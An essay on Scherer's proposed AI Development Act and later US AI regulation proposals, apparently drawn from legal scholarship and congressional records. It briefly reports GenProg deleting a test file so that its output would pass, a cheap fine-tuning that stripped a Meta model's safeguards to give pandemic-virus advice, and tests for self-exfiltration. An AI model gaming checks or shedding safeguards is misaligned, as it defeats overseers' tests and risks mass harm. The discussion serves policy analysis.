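# Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal for an AI agency: its reception and influence

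## What Scherer proposed: an agency, a safety certificate and two liability rules

The Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA) is a proposed US federal statute that Matthew Scherer, a lawyer from Portland, Oregon, sketched in a 2016 law review article. It is unrelated to Canada's later Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which has the same acronym. AIDA would set up a federal agency to test AI systems and certify the safe ones. Certification would be voluntary, but the companies behind an uncertified system would have to compensate anyone it harmed, even if they had been careful. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove carelessness to win compensation.

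Scherer posted a first version online at the end of May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the finished article in its spring 2016 issue. The draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2015) described the scheme as an indirect form of regulation through "differential tort liability", tort being the law under which people sue for wrongful harm. *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016) reported that public warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak had drawn Scherer to the subject. Few lawyers had written about it, though *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) pointed to a somewhat better-developed literature on robots and a few state laws on driverless cars and drones. As far as Scherer could tell, nobody had asked which branch of government was best equipped to regulate AI, but the law professor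 Ryan Calo had already proposed a federal body for robotics.

### Why AI looked hard to regulate

A regulator needs a definition of AI, and Scherer could not find a usable one. The leading textbook offered eight. Definitions based on goals only replace one difficult word with another. Definitions based on rational action include harmless chess programs but exclude erratic systems that might be dangerous because they are unpredictable. He settled for defining AI as machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, and admitted that this was circular.

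Scherer also worried about foreseeability, because courts hesitate to hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. His example was C-Path, a program for studying cancer tissue. It found, against prevailing medical opinion, that the tissue around breast tumours predicted the course of the disease better than the cancer cells did. That finding was useful, but a system could produce a harmful surprise in the same way. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, a court might treat what it learned as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original maker from liability, and the victim could be left with nobody to sue.

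Scherer also saw a problem of control. He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. Even a loss of general control would do little damage if the system's objectives matched the public's, but he thought this would be hard to ensure. Lawsuits are a poor remedy when nobody can stop the system, because they begin only after the harm.

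Regulating AI before it causes harm is also difficult because of how people build it. Scherer called the research discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure), diffuse (its participants may live in different countries), discrete (they may write components at different times without coordinating) and opaque (outsiders may be unable to see how the result works). He found that by April 2015 users of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, had made more than 18,000 modifications to it, and that nine people made nineteen on one day that month. By contrast, an inspector of a nuclear plant knows its address and owner. John Danaher, writing on the draft of Scherer's paper in IEET's *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, sorted the obstacles into arguments about defining AI, regulating it after harm occurs and regulating it beforehand.

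Scherer still thought regulation was possible. He expected large companies to do most of the important work because they had the money, staff and computing power, and he cited Google's $500 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014. This forecast has held up well. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a handful of companies, with spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This matters to AIDA because the threat of liability works best on companies that a court can find and that have something to lose.

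### Who should decide what

Scherer based AIDA's structure on a comparison of legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislators have the best claim to speak for the public, so he had them set goals and decide how much risk to accept. They lack technical knowledge, but they can delegate to an agency, which can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and act before anyone gets hurt. Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case and at dividing responsibility among several parties.

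Scherer had little faith in courts as judges of a whole technology. They consider it only after it has caused harm, and only through the incident before them. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, and a party with enough money can find an expert to swear to almost anything. He also acknowledged that agencies have weaknesses. The few people who understand a new technology can earn more in industry, specialists in today's AI may struggle to assess later systems, and federal rules take so long to make that a product may be obsolete before they apply. He argued only that an agency would judge safety better than a jury would.

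### From application to certificate

The statute would begin by stating its purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. It would leave most of the detail to the new body, which Scherer calls the Agency. The executive branch would appoint the Agency's Board of Governors, subject to the legislature's approval. The Board would make the rules after publishing drafts several months in advance, holding public hearings and taking comments. A certification staff with training or experience in AI would decide individual applications.

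The Board would also have to define AI, a problem Scherer had set aside. It would have to revisit its definition periodically, and the legislature would have to ratify each version, because the definition determines the scope of the Agency's powers.

A developer who wanted a certificate would start with tests in a closed environment. Because developers would need test data to apply, AIDA would exempt testing from strict liability if it followed the Agency's rules. Scherer suggested that those rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, on systems with access to a 3-D printer or on systems above some threshold of computing power. The Agency could amend the rules with immediate effect, then take public comment and hold a ratifying vote afterwards.

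The application itself would contain:

- the complete source code
- a description of every hardware and software environment in which the developer had tested the system
- the results of those tests
- any other information that bears on safety

The Agency would then run its own tests and measure the system against the Board's published standards. Scherer's examples of what the standards might cover are the risk of physical harm, goal alignment and the means of human control. He did not say how an examiner would test for goal alignment.

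Disclosure on this scale would probably meet resistance. Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gave his personal views in response to Scherer's 2018 talk, also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He recalled the industry's anger when the commission proposed a repository for the source code of trading algorithms. Firms feared for their trade secrets, and it was unclear whether the commission could make sense of the code. Under AIDA, a company could keep its code private by going without a certificate, but it is just as unclear whether the Agency could understand the code it did receive.

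The Agency could certify a system only for certain settings, or only when used with certain safety procedures. It could offer a fast track to a company that held a certificate for one use, such as driverless cars, and wanted another for aircraft. New versions of a certified system would get a similar short procedure, which Scherer thought might follow the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) abbreviated process for generic drugs. The comparison is loose because a generic copies an approved drug, while a new version of an AI system may differ from the old one in important ways.

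Programs already in commercial operation twelve months before AIDA's enactment would be presumed exempt, to avoid upsetting the expectations of companies and customers. The Agency could still create a separate procedure to review older systems that looked dangerous.

### The two liability rules

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff suing for negligence must ordinarily show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In the standard American example, the sale of defective products, the plaintiff must still prove a defect. Scherer's rule for uncertified AI looks harsher, because he wrote of strict liability for the harm that the AI causes and did not mention a defect.

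Liability for uncertified systems would also be joint and several. Traditionally, according to a legal textbook on Open Casebook, this means the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one defendant, who may then sue the others for contribution. Suppose a court awards $1 million against a developer, a distributor and a hospital that used the system, and the developer has gone bankrupt. The plaintiff can collect the full sum from the hospital, which must then recover what it can from the distributor. Without joint liability, the plaintiff would lose the developer's share. Scherer expected this rule to make distributors and operators examine uncertified systems carefully before selling or using them, so that developers would face pressure from customers as well as from the Agency.

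For certified systems, the plaintiff would have to prove negligence in design, manufacture or operation. Scherer called this a partial regulatory compliance defence, meaning that the certificate would limit claims without barring them. If the plaintiff won but every private party involved in developing or operating the system was insolvent, the plaintiff could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the Agency and financed by its fees or by money from Congress. The fund would cover only certified systems, so the victim of an uncertified system could not collect a judgment if the system's makers and sellers were all insolvent.

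After any successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the Agency would have to publish a report, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after air accidents. It would thus have to account publicly for its own mistakes when a plaintiff had proved them.

Software changes after it leaves the developer, so the parties would often dispute whether the system that caused the harm was the one the Agency had certified. Scherer proposed a pre-trial hearing at which the judge would decide whether the system still conformed to a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, at what stage it had stopped conforming. That stage would determine which defendants had limited liability and which had strict liability. For example, if a distributor had altered a developer's certified diagnostic program, the developer would face a negligence claim and the distributor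 would be strictly liable. The Agency could also withdraw limited liability from a developer who sold to a distributor without a contract forbidding modifications.

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so a federal statute that changes it needs a basis in the Constitution and has to settle how much state law it displaces. Scherer outlined the institutional design and left these legal questions to whoever might draft the bill.

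### What a certificate would be worth

Scherer gave no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and victims could prove negligence in 30% of such cases. Without a certificate, its expected liability is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year. With one, it pays only when victims prove negligence, so its expected liability falls to $150,000. Certification is worthwhile if it costs the firm less than $350,000 a year, including fees, delay and the exposure of its code.

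Now suppose that the firm has only $20 million to lose. It cannot pay more than that under either rule, and the incentive shrinks.

| Harm | Most the firm can pay | Expected liability, uncertified | Expected liability, certified | Gain from certifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million or more | $500,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| $50 million | $20 million | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
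| $5 billion | $20 million | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

In general, a firm's gain from certifying is p × min(H, A) × (1 − q), where p is the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm, A the firm's assets and q the chance that victims can prove negligence. Once H exceeds A, further harm does not increase the gain. In the last row, the expected harm to the public is $50 million a year, a hundred times that in the row above, but the firm's gain is the same.

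Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose no more than its $100 million in assets. Such a firm engages in too much risky activity and takes too little care. Shavell also showed that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing in negligence, so care can be worthwhile even for a firm with modest assets, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payout less likely.

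This is a problem for AIDA, which reserves strict liability for uncertified systems. A developer with little money may have less reason to be careful under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell's result, however, assumes that courts can tell whether a firm took care, and Scherer's own account of opaque systems gives reason to doubt that they could. Joint and several liability also reduces the problem if a party further down the supply chain has more money. The Agency's fund would compensate some victims of certified systems, but it would not put any more of the developer's money at risk.

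The example leaves out any effect of certification on safety, and the case for AIDA depends on it. If the chance of an accident is still 1% after testing, the $350,000 that the solvent firm saves is a loss its victims bear without compensation. The public benefits only if the Agency's scrutiny, or firms' desire to pass it, prevents more harm than the process costs.

### The alternatives

Scherer listed other approaches and called them at least as plausible as his own. The least intrusive was public funding for safety research, perhaps with tort rules that penalise developers who ignore the results. Elsewhere in the article, he doubted that subsidies alone would achieve much, because private companies were spending so much more.

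Compulsory insurance directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because a premium that reflects the risk makes a firm pay for the expected loss in advance, spread over time. It has to be compulsory because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, a firm has no interest in insuring against liabilities it could never pay. If the firm with $20 million had to insure fully against the $50 million accident, a fair premium would be $500,000 without a certificate and $150,000 with one, and the gain from certifying would return to $350,000. Insurance might therefore work better as an addition to AIDA than as a substitute for it. But insurance can make a firm less careful when the insurer cannot observe its precautions, as Shavell showed in 1986, and in the 2018 talk Scherer said that insurers find new technologies hard to price and very large risks hard to cover at all.

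Another possibility was legal personhood for AI systems, which would let them own assets and be sued directly. Courts could hold a system's owners liable if it had too little capital. A "minimum wage" for systems that do discretionary human work could fund compensation for expected harms. Disclosure laws would instead require companies to publish their code and specifications, relying on the public to spot dangers much as Wikipedia's readers correct its errors.

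The strictest option was approval modeled on the FDA's, which keeps a drug off the market until it has passed several phases of testing. Scherer had designed AIDA to avoid this because he feared that an agency with the power to ban systems would stifle innovation. But he conceded that it "might be necessary" if AI does pose a catastrophic risk. His liability-based mechanism is weakest against such harms, because the damages would far exceed what any defendant could pay.

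Scherer offered AIDA to start a conversation and said it was neither a complete blueprint nor the final word. By 2018 he was more willing to rule out an FDA-type system for AI. He asked himself in front of an audience whether he was suggesting one and answered, "Absolutely not". He told the same audience that he was not confident AIDA was the right approach either.

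## How legal scholars and policy bodies have used the article

In 2015, John Danaher used the draft to discuss Scherer's whole argument, including the obstacles to regulating AI, the comparison of institutions and AIDA itself. Two later law review articles, from 2017 and 2024, call for stricter public control of AI and cover much of the same ground without discussing Scherer's proposal. They still help in judging AIDA because they partly answer Danaher's objections and raise some that he did not.

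### Danaher's objections

Danaher's second post on the draft, for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared legislatures, agencies and courts in a way meant to apply to most Western countries. He agreed that a specialist agency was best placed to write detailed rules for AI, but he expected it to have trouble finding staff because AI draws on statistics, linguistics, psychology and economics as well as computer science. An important advance might also come from a field the agency had overlooked. Scherer had argued that courts judge with hindsight and so tend to exaggerate a technology's risks. Danaher thought this might be a good thing if AI threatened human survival, but that courts would still be too slow.

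He found AIDA clever, "in a way", because it would encourage safe systems without burdening developers with compliance rules. But he thought it neglected two of the difficulties Scherer had described.

One problem was finding somebody to regulate, because an American statute may not reach developers who are scattered across several countries and belong to no single organisation. Danaher guessed that Scherer's answer was joint and several liability, which gives everyone involved a reason to want a certificate. Danaher replied that this works only if the developers are trying to make something like a consumer product, since there may be no distributor to sue if nobody sells the system.

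*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how this could happen. Meta had trained a language model, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating a pandemic virus.

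If the Agency had certified the original model and a stranger altered it in this way, a judge applying AIDA would find that the altered model no longer matched the certified one, and the stranger would be strictly liable. If nobody could identify the stranger, the victim would have to seek compensation from Meta. AIDA's rule about contracts that forbid modifications would not help, because a model that anyone can download has no distributor to sign one. Anyone drafting the bill would have to decide whether publishing a model counts as careless or forfeits the certificate's protection altogether.

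In his other objection, Danaher asked how the Agency's staff could certify a system as safe if its makers could not predict what it would do.

AIDA offers a partial answer, because the Agency could limit a certificate to certain settings or require safety procedures. A diagnostic program certified only for use under a doctor's supervision can surprise the doctor without necessarily harming the patient. Such limits help less with a system that acts on its own or behaves differently in testing than in use. Arbel and colleagues cite GenProg, a program for repairing software. When its makers asked it to ensure that a program's output matched a test file, it deleted the file, so an examiner who checked only for mismatches would have passed it.

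### Testing without prediction

Andrew Tutt answers Danaher more fully in *An FDA for Algorithms*, published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. Tutt, then a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, agreed that nobody could reliably predict or explain what a learning system would do. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its engineers could offer only several possible reasons. But the FDA faces a similar problem with drugs. Chemists often cannot predict how a drug will affect the body, and sometimes cannot explain the effect afterwards, so the FDA relies on controlled trials.

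A regulator could treat software the same way, by measuring how often it fails, without having to predict its individual decisions. Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car requires 95% confidence that the car will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012.

The drawback is the amount of testing required. If fatal accidents occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). For a car that only just fails the standard, that chance falls to 5% after about 265 million miles, so the manufacturer would need to drive that far without a fatal accident to show that its car meets the standard. One fatal accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles.

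Statistical testing therefore suits common, limited harms, for which there is plenty of evidence. It cannot show that a system has a negligible chance of causing a one-time catastrophe, and it provides little evidence about a system that has changed since the test. Danaher expected people who fear such a catastrophe to see little value in AIDA, although he thought it would probably be better than nothing. Tutt's method gives these people no strong reason to change their minds.

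### Who proposed a federal agency first

Ryan Calo's white paper *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* appeared in 2014, the year before Scherer's draft. In passages that Tutt quotes, Calo argued that robots pose problems for the law that computers and the internet did not. He complained that agencies, states and courts were dealing with them separately. Drones, for instance, rarely came up in discussions of driverless cars, although they raise similar questions about safety and privacy.

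Tutt acknowledged drawing on Calo's paper but disagreed with Calo about what the agency should regulate. He thought the new difficulties came from learning algorithms, whether or not they were inside a robot. None of the 182 footnotes in his article cites Scherer, whose draft had been online since May 2015.

Tutt and Scherer both wanted a central agency that could pool expertise, and both observed that the same AI might be used in a car and an aircraft. Tutt also worried, as Scherer had, about how to divide responsibility when one company writes the code, another supplies the data and a third uses the system. But these are natural concerns for anyone thinking about the subject, and Tutt cited other scholars on liability. The similarities are weak evidence that he borrowed from Scherer, especially since he openly credited Calo.

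### Approval or an incentive

The two proposals differ most over uncertified systems. Under AIDA, a company could sell one if it accepted strict liability, while Tutt's plan would ban the sale or distribution of certain kinds of algorithm until the agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. The agency could approve a system with restrictions, such as allowing a cruise-control algorithm only on motorways, and the law could punish anyone who marketed it for another purpose.

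Tutt wanted to require approval for only some algorithms. He suggested classifying them on a scale from "white box" programs, which follow fixed instructions, through less predictable systems to ones that can improve themselves. Most algorithms would escape federal scrutiny, and for others the agency might only set standards or require disclosure. This partly addresses Scherer's fear that requiring prior approval would stifle innovation, but a dangerous system placed in the wrong class could reach the market unexamined.

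AIDA depends less on getting such a scale right. It would apply strict liability to every uncertified system that met the Agency's definition of AI, but the owner of a harmless chess program would owe almost no damages. The burden would rise with the harm a system was likely to cause, up to what its owner could afford. Beyond that limit, Tutt's approach has the advantage because a ban on sales stops a small company as effectively as a large one, if the regulator can enforce it.

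Tutt also doubted that courts could handle algorithmic harm well. He gave the example of a self-driving car that deliberately causes an accident to avoid a worse one. He argued that the law has a workable idea of negligence by a person, but not by an algorithm. Tracing the cause would be hard too. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the fault could lie in its design or its training data, or the result could be chance.

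This matters for negligence claims over certified systems. Victims would sue the people who designed, made or operated the system, so a court would not need a theory of negligent algorithms. But they would still need to trace the harm to something those people did wrong. That is more difficult when the system is hard to understand, so a certificate for such a system is worth more to its maker and costs victims more. In the earlier invented example, if victims could prove negligence in only 10% of cases instead of 30%, the solvent firm's yearly gain from its certificate would rise from $350,000 to $450,000, and its victims would recover a third as much.

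Tutt said less about how approval should affect a company's liability. He suggested that the agency develop standards for dividing liability among programmers, distributors and users, and he expected innovators to want federal law to shield them from state rules and lawsuits. A complete shield would protect companies more than Scherer's certificate, which leaves negligence claims in place. AIDA's central idea is to reward voluntary testing with reduced liability, which Tutt did not propose.

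Tutt defended prior approval mainly with the FDA's history. In 1937 an American manufacturer sold a children's medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the following year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. Congress strengthened the rules for clinical trials after thalidomide caused birth defects around the world. Tutt wanted it to create the algorithm agency before a similar disaster.

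The history shows how approval systems come about, but not whether one would suit software. A tablet's ingredients stay the same after the FDA approves it, while a developer may update a program every week. AIDA at least provides a short procedure for new versions and a court hearing on whether a system still matches its certificate. Tutt's agency would need something similar.

### Licences and lawsuits together

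Arbel and colleagues went further than Tutt. They wanted regulators to oversee a system's design, objectives, training and testing, as well as its release. A licensing law could require a company to get permission before developing a new system or putting an existing one to a new use.

Arbel and colleagues describe a training run at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what the human raters had marked as worst. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues thought the company should treat this as a major accident, even though it had not released the model. AIDA would have the Agency make rules for testing before certification, including limits on network access. Those rules might keep a faulty model contained, but AIDA does not require anyone to approve a training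 run.

They also wanted people to be able to sue. Lawsuits can alert the public to a dangerous system before a legislature acts, and the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to test their products. They noted that many scholars favour strict liability for AI because developers are better placed than victims to foresee and prevent harm. They did not propose relaxing liability for licensed companies.

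| | Scherer | Tutt | Arbel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would need permission | Nobody, because certification is voluntary | Sellers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms | Companies developing a new system or using one in a new context |
| What happens without it | The company can sell the system but faces strict liability | The company cannot sell or distribute the system | The company cannot go ahead |
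| Lawsuits over an approved system | Victims must prove negligence | The agency would help set liability standards | Lawsuits continue alongside licensing |

Their case against voluntary measures challenges AIDA. They argued that in a competitive market, being first is worth so much that companies have little reason to follow voluntary guidelines. AIDA offers a stronger incentive than guidelines do, because a certificate reduces the damages a company expects to pay. But that saving has to exceed the business a company loses while it waits for certification, so a slow Agency could leave the most competitive companies outside the scheme.

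The deeper disagreement is about catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues recommended a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under AIDA, the worst outcome is that a company decides to risk strict liability and its system causes a disaster that damages can't repair. A licensing law would at least give a regulator the chance to refuse permission. Arbel and colleagues accepted that caution might mean giving up large benefits, but argued that extinction is irreversible, while later generations could always choose to go faster.

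Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so the argument is strongest when nobody can estimate the probability. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and expects licensing to delay useful medical or scientific work, has reason to prefer AIDA. Scherer conceded in 2016 that catastrophic risk might justify prior approval, so the dispute is partly about the facts.

Arbel and colleagues wrote that legal scholars had said little about whether to regulate AI as a technology, and named Noam Kolt and Simon Chesterman as notable exceptions. They also described their article as among the first in law to address the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue goals that match human values. Nine years earlier, Scherer had made alignment with human interests one of AIDA's stated purposes. Of the 442 footnotes before their article's conclusion, four cite Tutt and none cites Scherer.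 The missing citation gives no support to the idea that their licensing plan came from his, though the three may still have read him.

### Regulators with little money or knowledge

All these plans depend on the government being able to build a capable regulator. Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017), in *Nudging Robots*, were less confident that it could. They argued that governments had lost resources while technology companies had gained power, and that industry had begun to regulate itself through codes of practice and standards. They proposed that governments start by "nudging" developers, which meant signalling what was expected of them. Regulators would then work with the industry to learn about the technology, sort its uses by risk and regulate the most dangerous first.

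AIDA would also influence companies without commanding them, but its incentive is much stronger than a signal and it requires far more from the state. The Agency would have to write standards, read source code and run its own tests from the start. Fees from applicants might cover some of the cost but would not supply the experts. If the Agency certified systems it did not understand, it would reduce victims' rights without improving safety. Guihot and colleagues' gradual approach would let regulators learn before they had to make such decisions, but in the meantime they would rely heavily on the companies they regulate for information.

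Scherer presented his proposal to a policy audience at a 2018 conference held by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Greg Scopino, who worked at a federal regulatory commission, responded with doubts about whether that commission could make sense of source code, but his response does not show that the commission had taken a position on the proposal.

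## Approval required before release: US licensing plans and the EU AI Act

AIDA would not penalise a company for skipping certification unless its system hurt someone. Under a licensing law, such as the one Tutt proposed in 2017, releasing a system without permission is itself an offence, so the government can act before anyone gets hurt. The EU AI Act also bans the sale of certain systems that have not gone through a set procedure, although companies can often carry it out themselves.

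The difference is largest for companies with little money. In the earlier hypothetical example, certification under AIDA would save a firm with $20 million in assets only $140,000 a year. If unlicensed release instead carried a fine of $1 million a day, and the regulator had an even chance of catching the firm after thirty days, the expected penalty would be $10 million, since the firm can lose only its $20 million. The fine is a stronger deterrent because it depends on the chance of getting caught, which is much higher here than the firm's 1% yearly chance of an accident.

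### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. Two of them wanted a new agency, according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license work on AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman said he had future systems in mind, not those of 2023. He said the easiest way to set the licensing threshold was by the computing power used to train a model, but he would have preferred to define the dangerous capabilities directly, such as helping to create new biological agents.

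Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level organisation with an approval process modelled on the FDA's. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. The agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could order a recall.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. But she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialised agency.

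Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would work. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, including in class actions.

Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, but agreed that clearer laws would help. Marcus said the plan would make many lawyers wealthy and that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. He also thought existing law had gaps. For example, it could deal with a single false statement but not with billions of pieces of misinformation from one source. He was open to lawsuits but did not want to rely on them alone. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

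As with AIDA, the threat of lawsuits would worry IBM much more than a company with nothing to lose. But Hawley offered lawsuits as a substitute for an agency. Nobody at the hearing suggested Scherer's idea of having an agency's findings determine how easily people could sue.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published an outline for a law that would both create an agency and allow lawsuits. Under the outline, an independent oversight body would run a licensing system for developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

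To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing them before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which partly answered Hawley's concern about industry control.

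The outline did not specify how sophisticated a model had to be to need a licence, or what test result would justify refusing one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supported the idea of a new body but pointed out that Congress would have to define what that body would license.

The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue companies when AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that the law recognises. They also wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They did not choose between negligence and strict liability, and a licence would not have reduced a company's exposure to lawsuits. The rest of their plan covered export controls, protections for consumers and children, and disclosure, including a public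 database of AI incidents.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to issue permits for the riskiest systems, monitor advanced computing hardware and use emergency powers against imminent threats. The group presented civil and criminal liability as penalties for breaking the rules or misusing AI. Liability would thus help enforce the permit system, whereas in AIDA it is the consequence of staying outside the system. Congress did not enact the model bill.

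### From licences to testing and audits

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on advanced AI that required testing but not a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over requested material, which might include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

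The department would run tests, including attacks by expert teams, and give each developer a report on the risks. But the bill doesn't require a system to pass these tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a system even if the report found serious risks. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering standards, certification, licensing and, if necessary, a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

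Two of the bill's details relate to problems in AIDA. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect, much as Scherer wanted the legislature to ratify the Agency's definition of AI. The bill also counts releasing a model for anyone to download as deployment, so a company like Meta would have to submit a sufficiently large model for testing before publishing it. Under AIDA, by contrast, a person harmed after a stranger removed the model's safeguards would have to look for someone to sue.

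LegisLetter's tracking page for S. 2938 lists no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The National Law Review reports that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would also require developers to take part in the Energy Department's evaluations before release.

The main proposal in the House, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published for comment in June 2026, relies on private auditors (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, licensed private organisations would audit large developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested models that companies volunteered, would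 get $100 million a year to set standards and oversee the auditors. No federal agency could veto a release. The draft would shield the auditors from liability, whereas Scherer's AIDA would protect developers whose systems had passed.

The House GAAIA discussion draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said this "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House.

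On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it keeps the audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size.

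Anthropic has made some of the strongest calls for a power to block AI models, though it would be subject to that power itself. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in June 2026 that President Trump's recent executive order on AI should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would make developers test their models, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, without having overly broad powers.

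Anthropic also wanted governments and industry to develop a pool of independent evaluators with funding and enough access to the leading models. A power to block release would stop short of the control over training that Arbel and colleagues wanted. But Axios reported that Amodei thought more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI systems became more of a threat.

### Objections to a new regulator

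At the hearing, Hawley worried about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Marcus feared a form of capture in which the rules do little except keep out small companies that cannot afford to comply. Altman also warned against burdening start-ups, and proposed applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. The later bills mostly follow this approach.

A high threshold protects small companies, but it makes capture more likely in another way, because the agency would deal with the same few firms year after year, depend on them for information and recruit from the same small group of experts. Conflict-of-interest rules help with recruitment but don't reduce the agency's dependence on firms for information. Anthropic's support for a power to block models raises the same suspicion. A company's support for a rule is a reason to examine who would benefit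 from it, but it does not show that the rule is bad.

Blumenthal worried more about resources. He told the hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked enough money and scientific expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found the same weakness in a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. The institute noted that there were only about five leading laboratories, and that government testing might be faster than building an industry of private assessors.

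Any approval system needs a rule for when the regulator is late. A deadline favours the developer, but without one an understaffed agency can keep a safe product off the market indefinitely. AIDA avoids this choice by letting a company sell while it waits, subject to strict liability.

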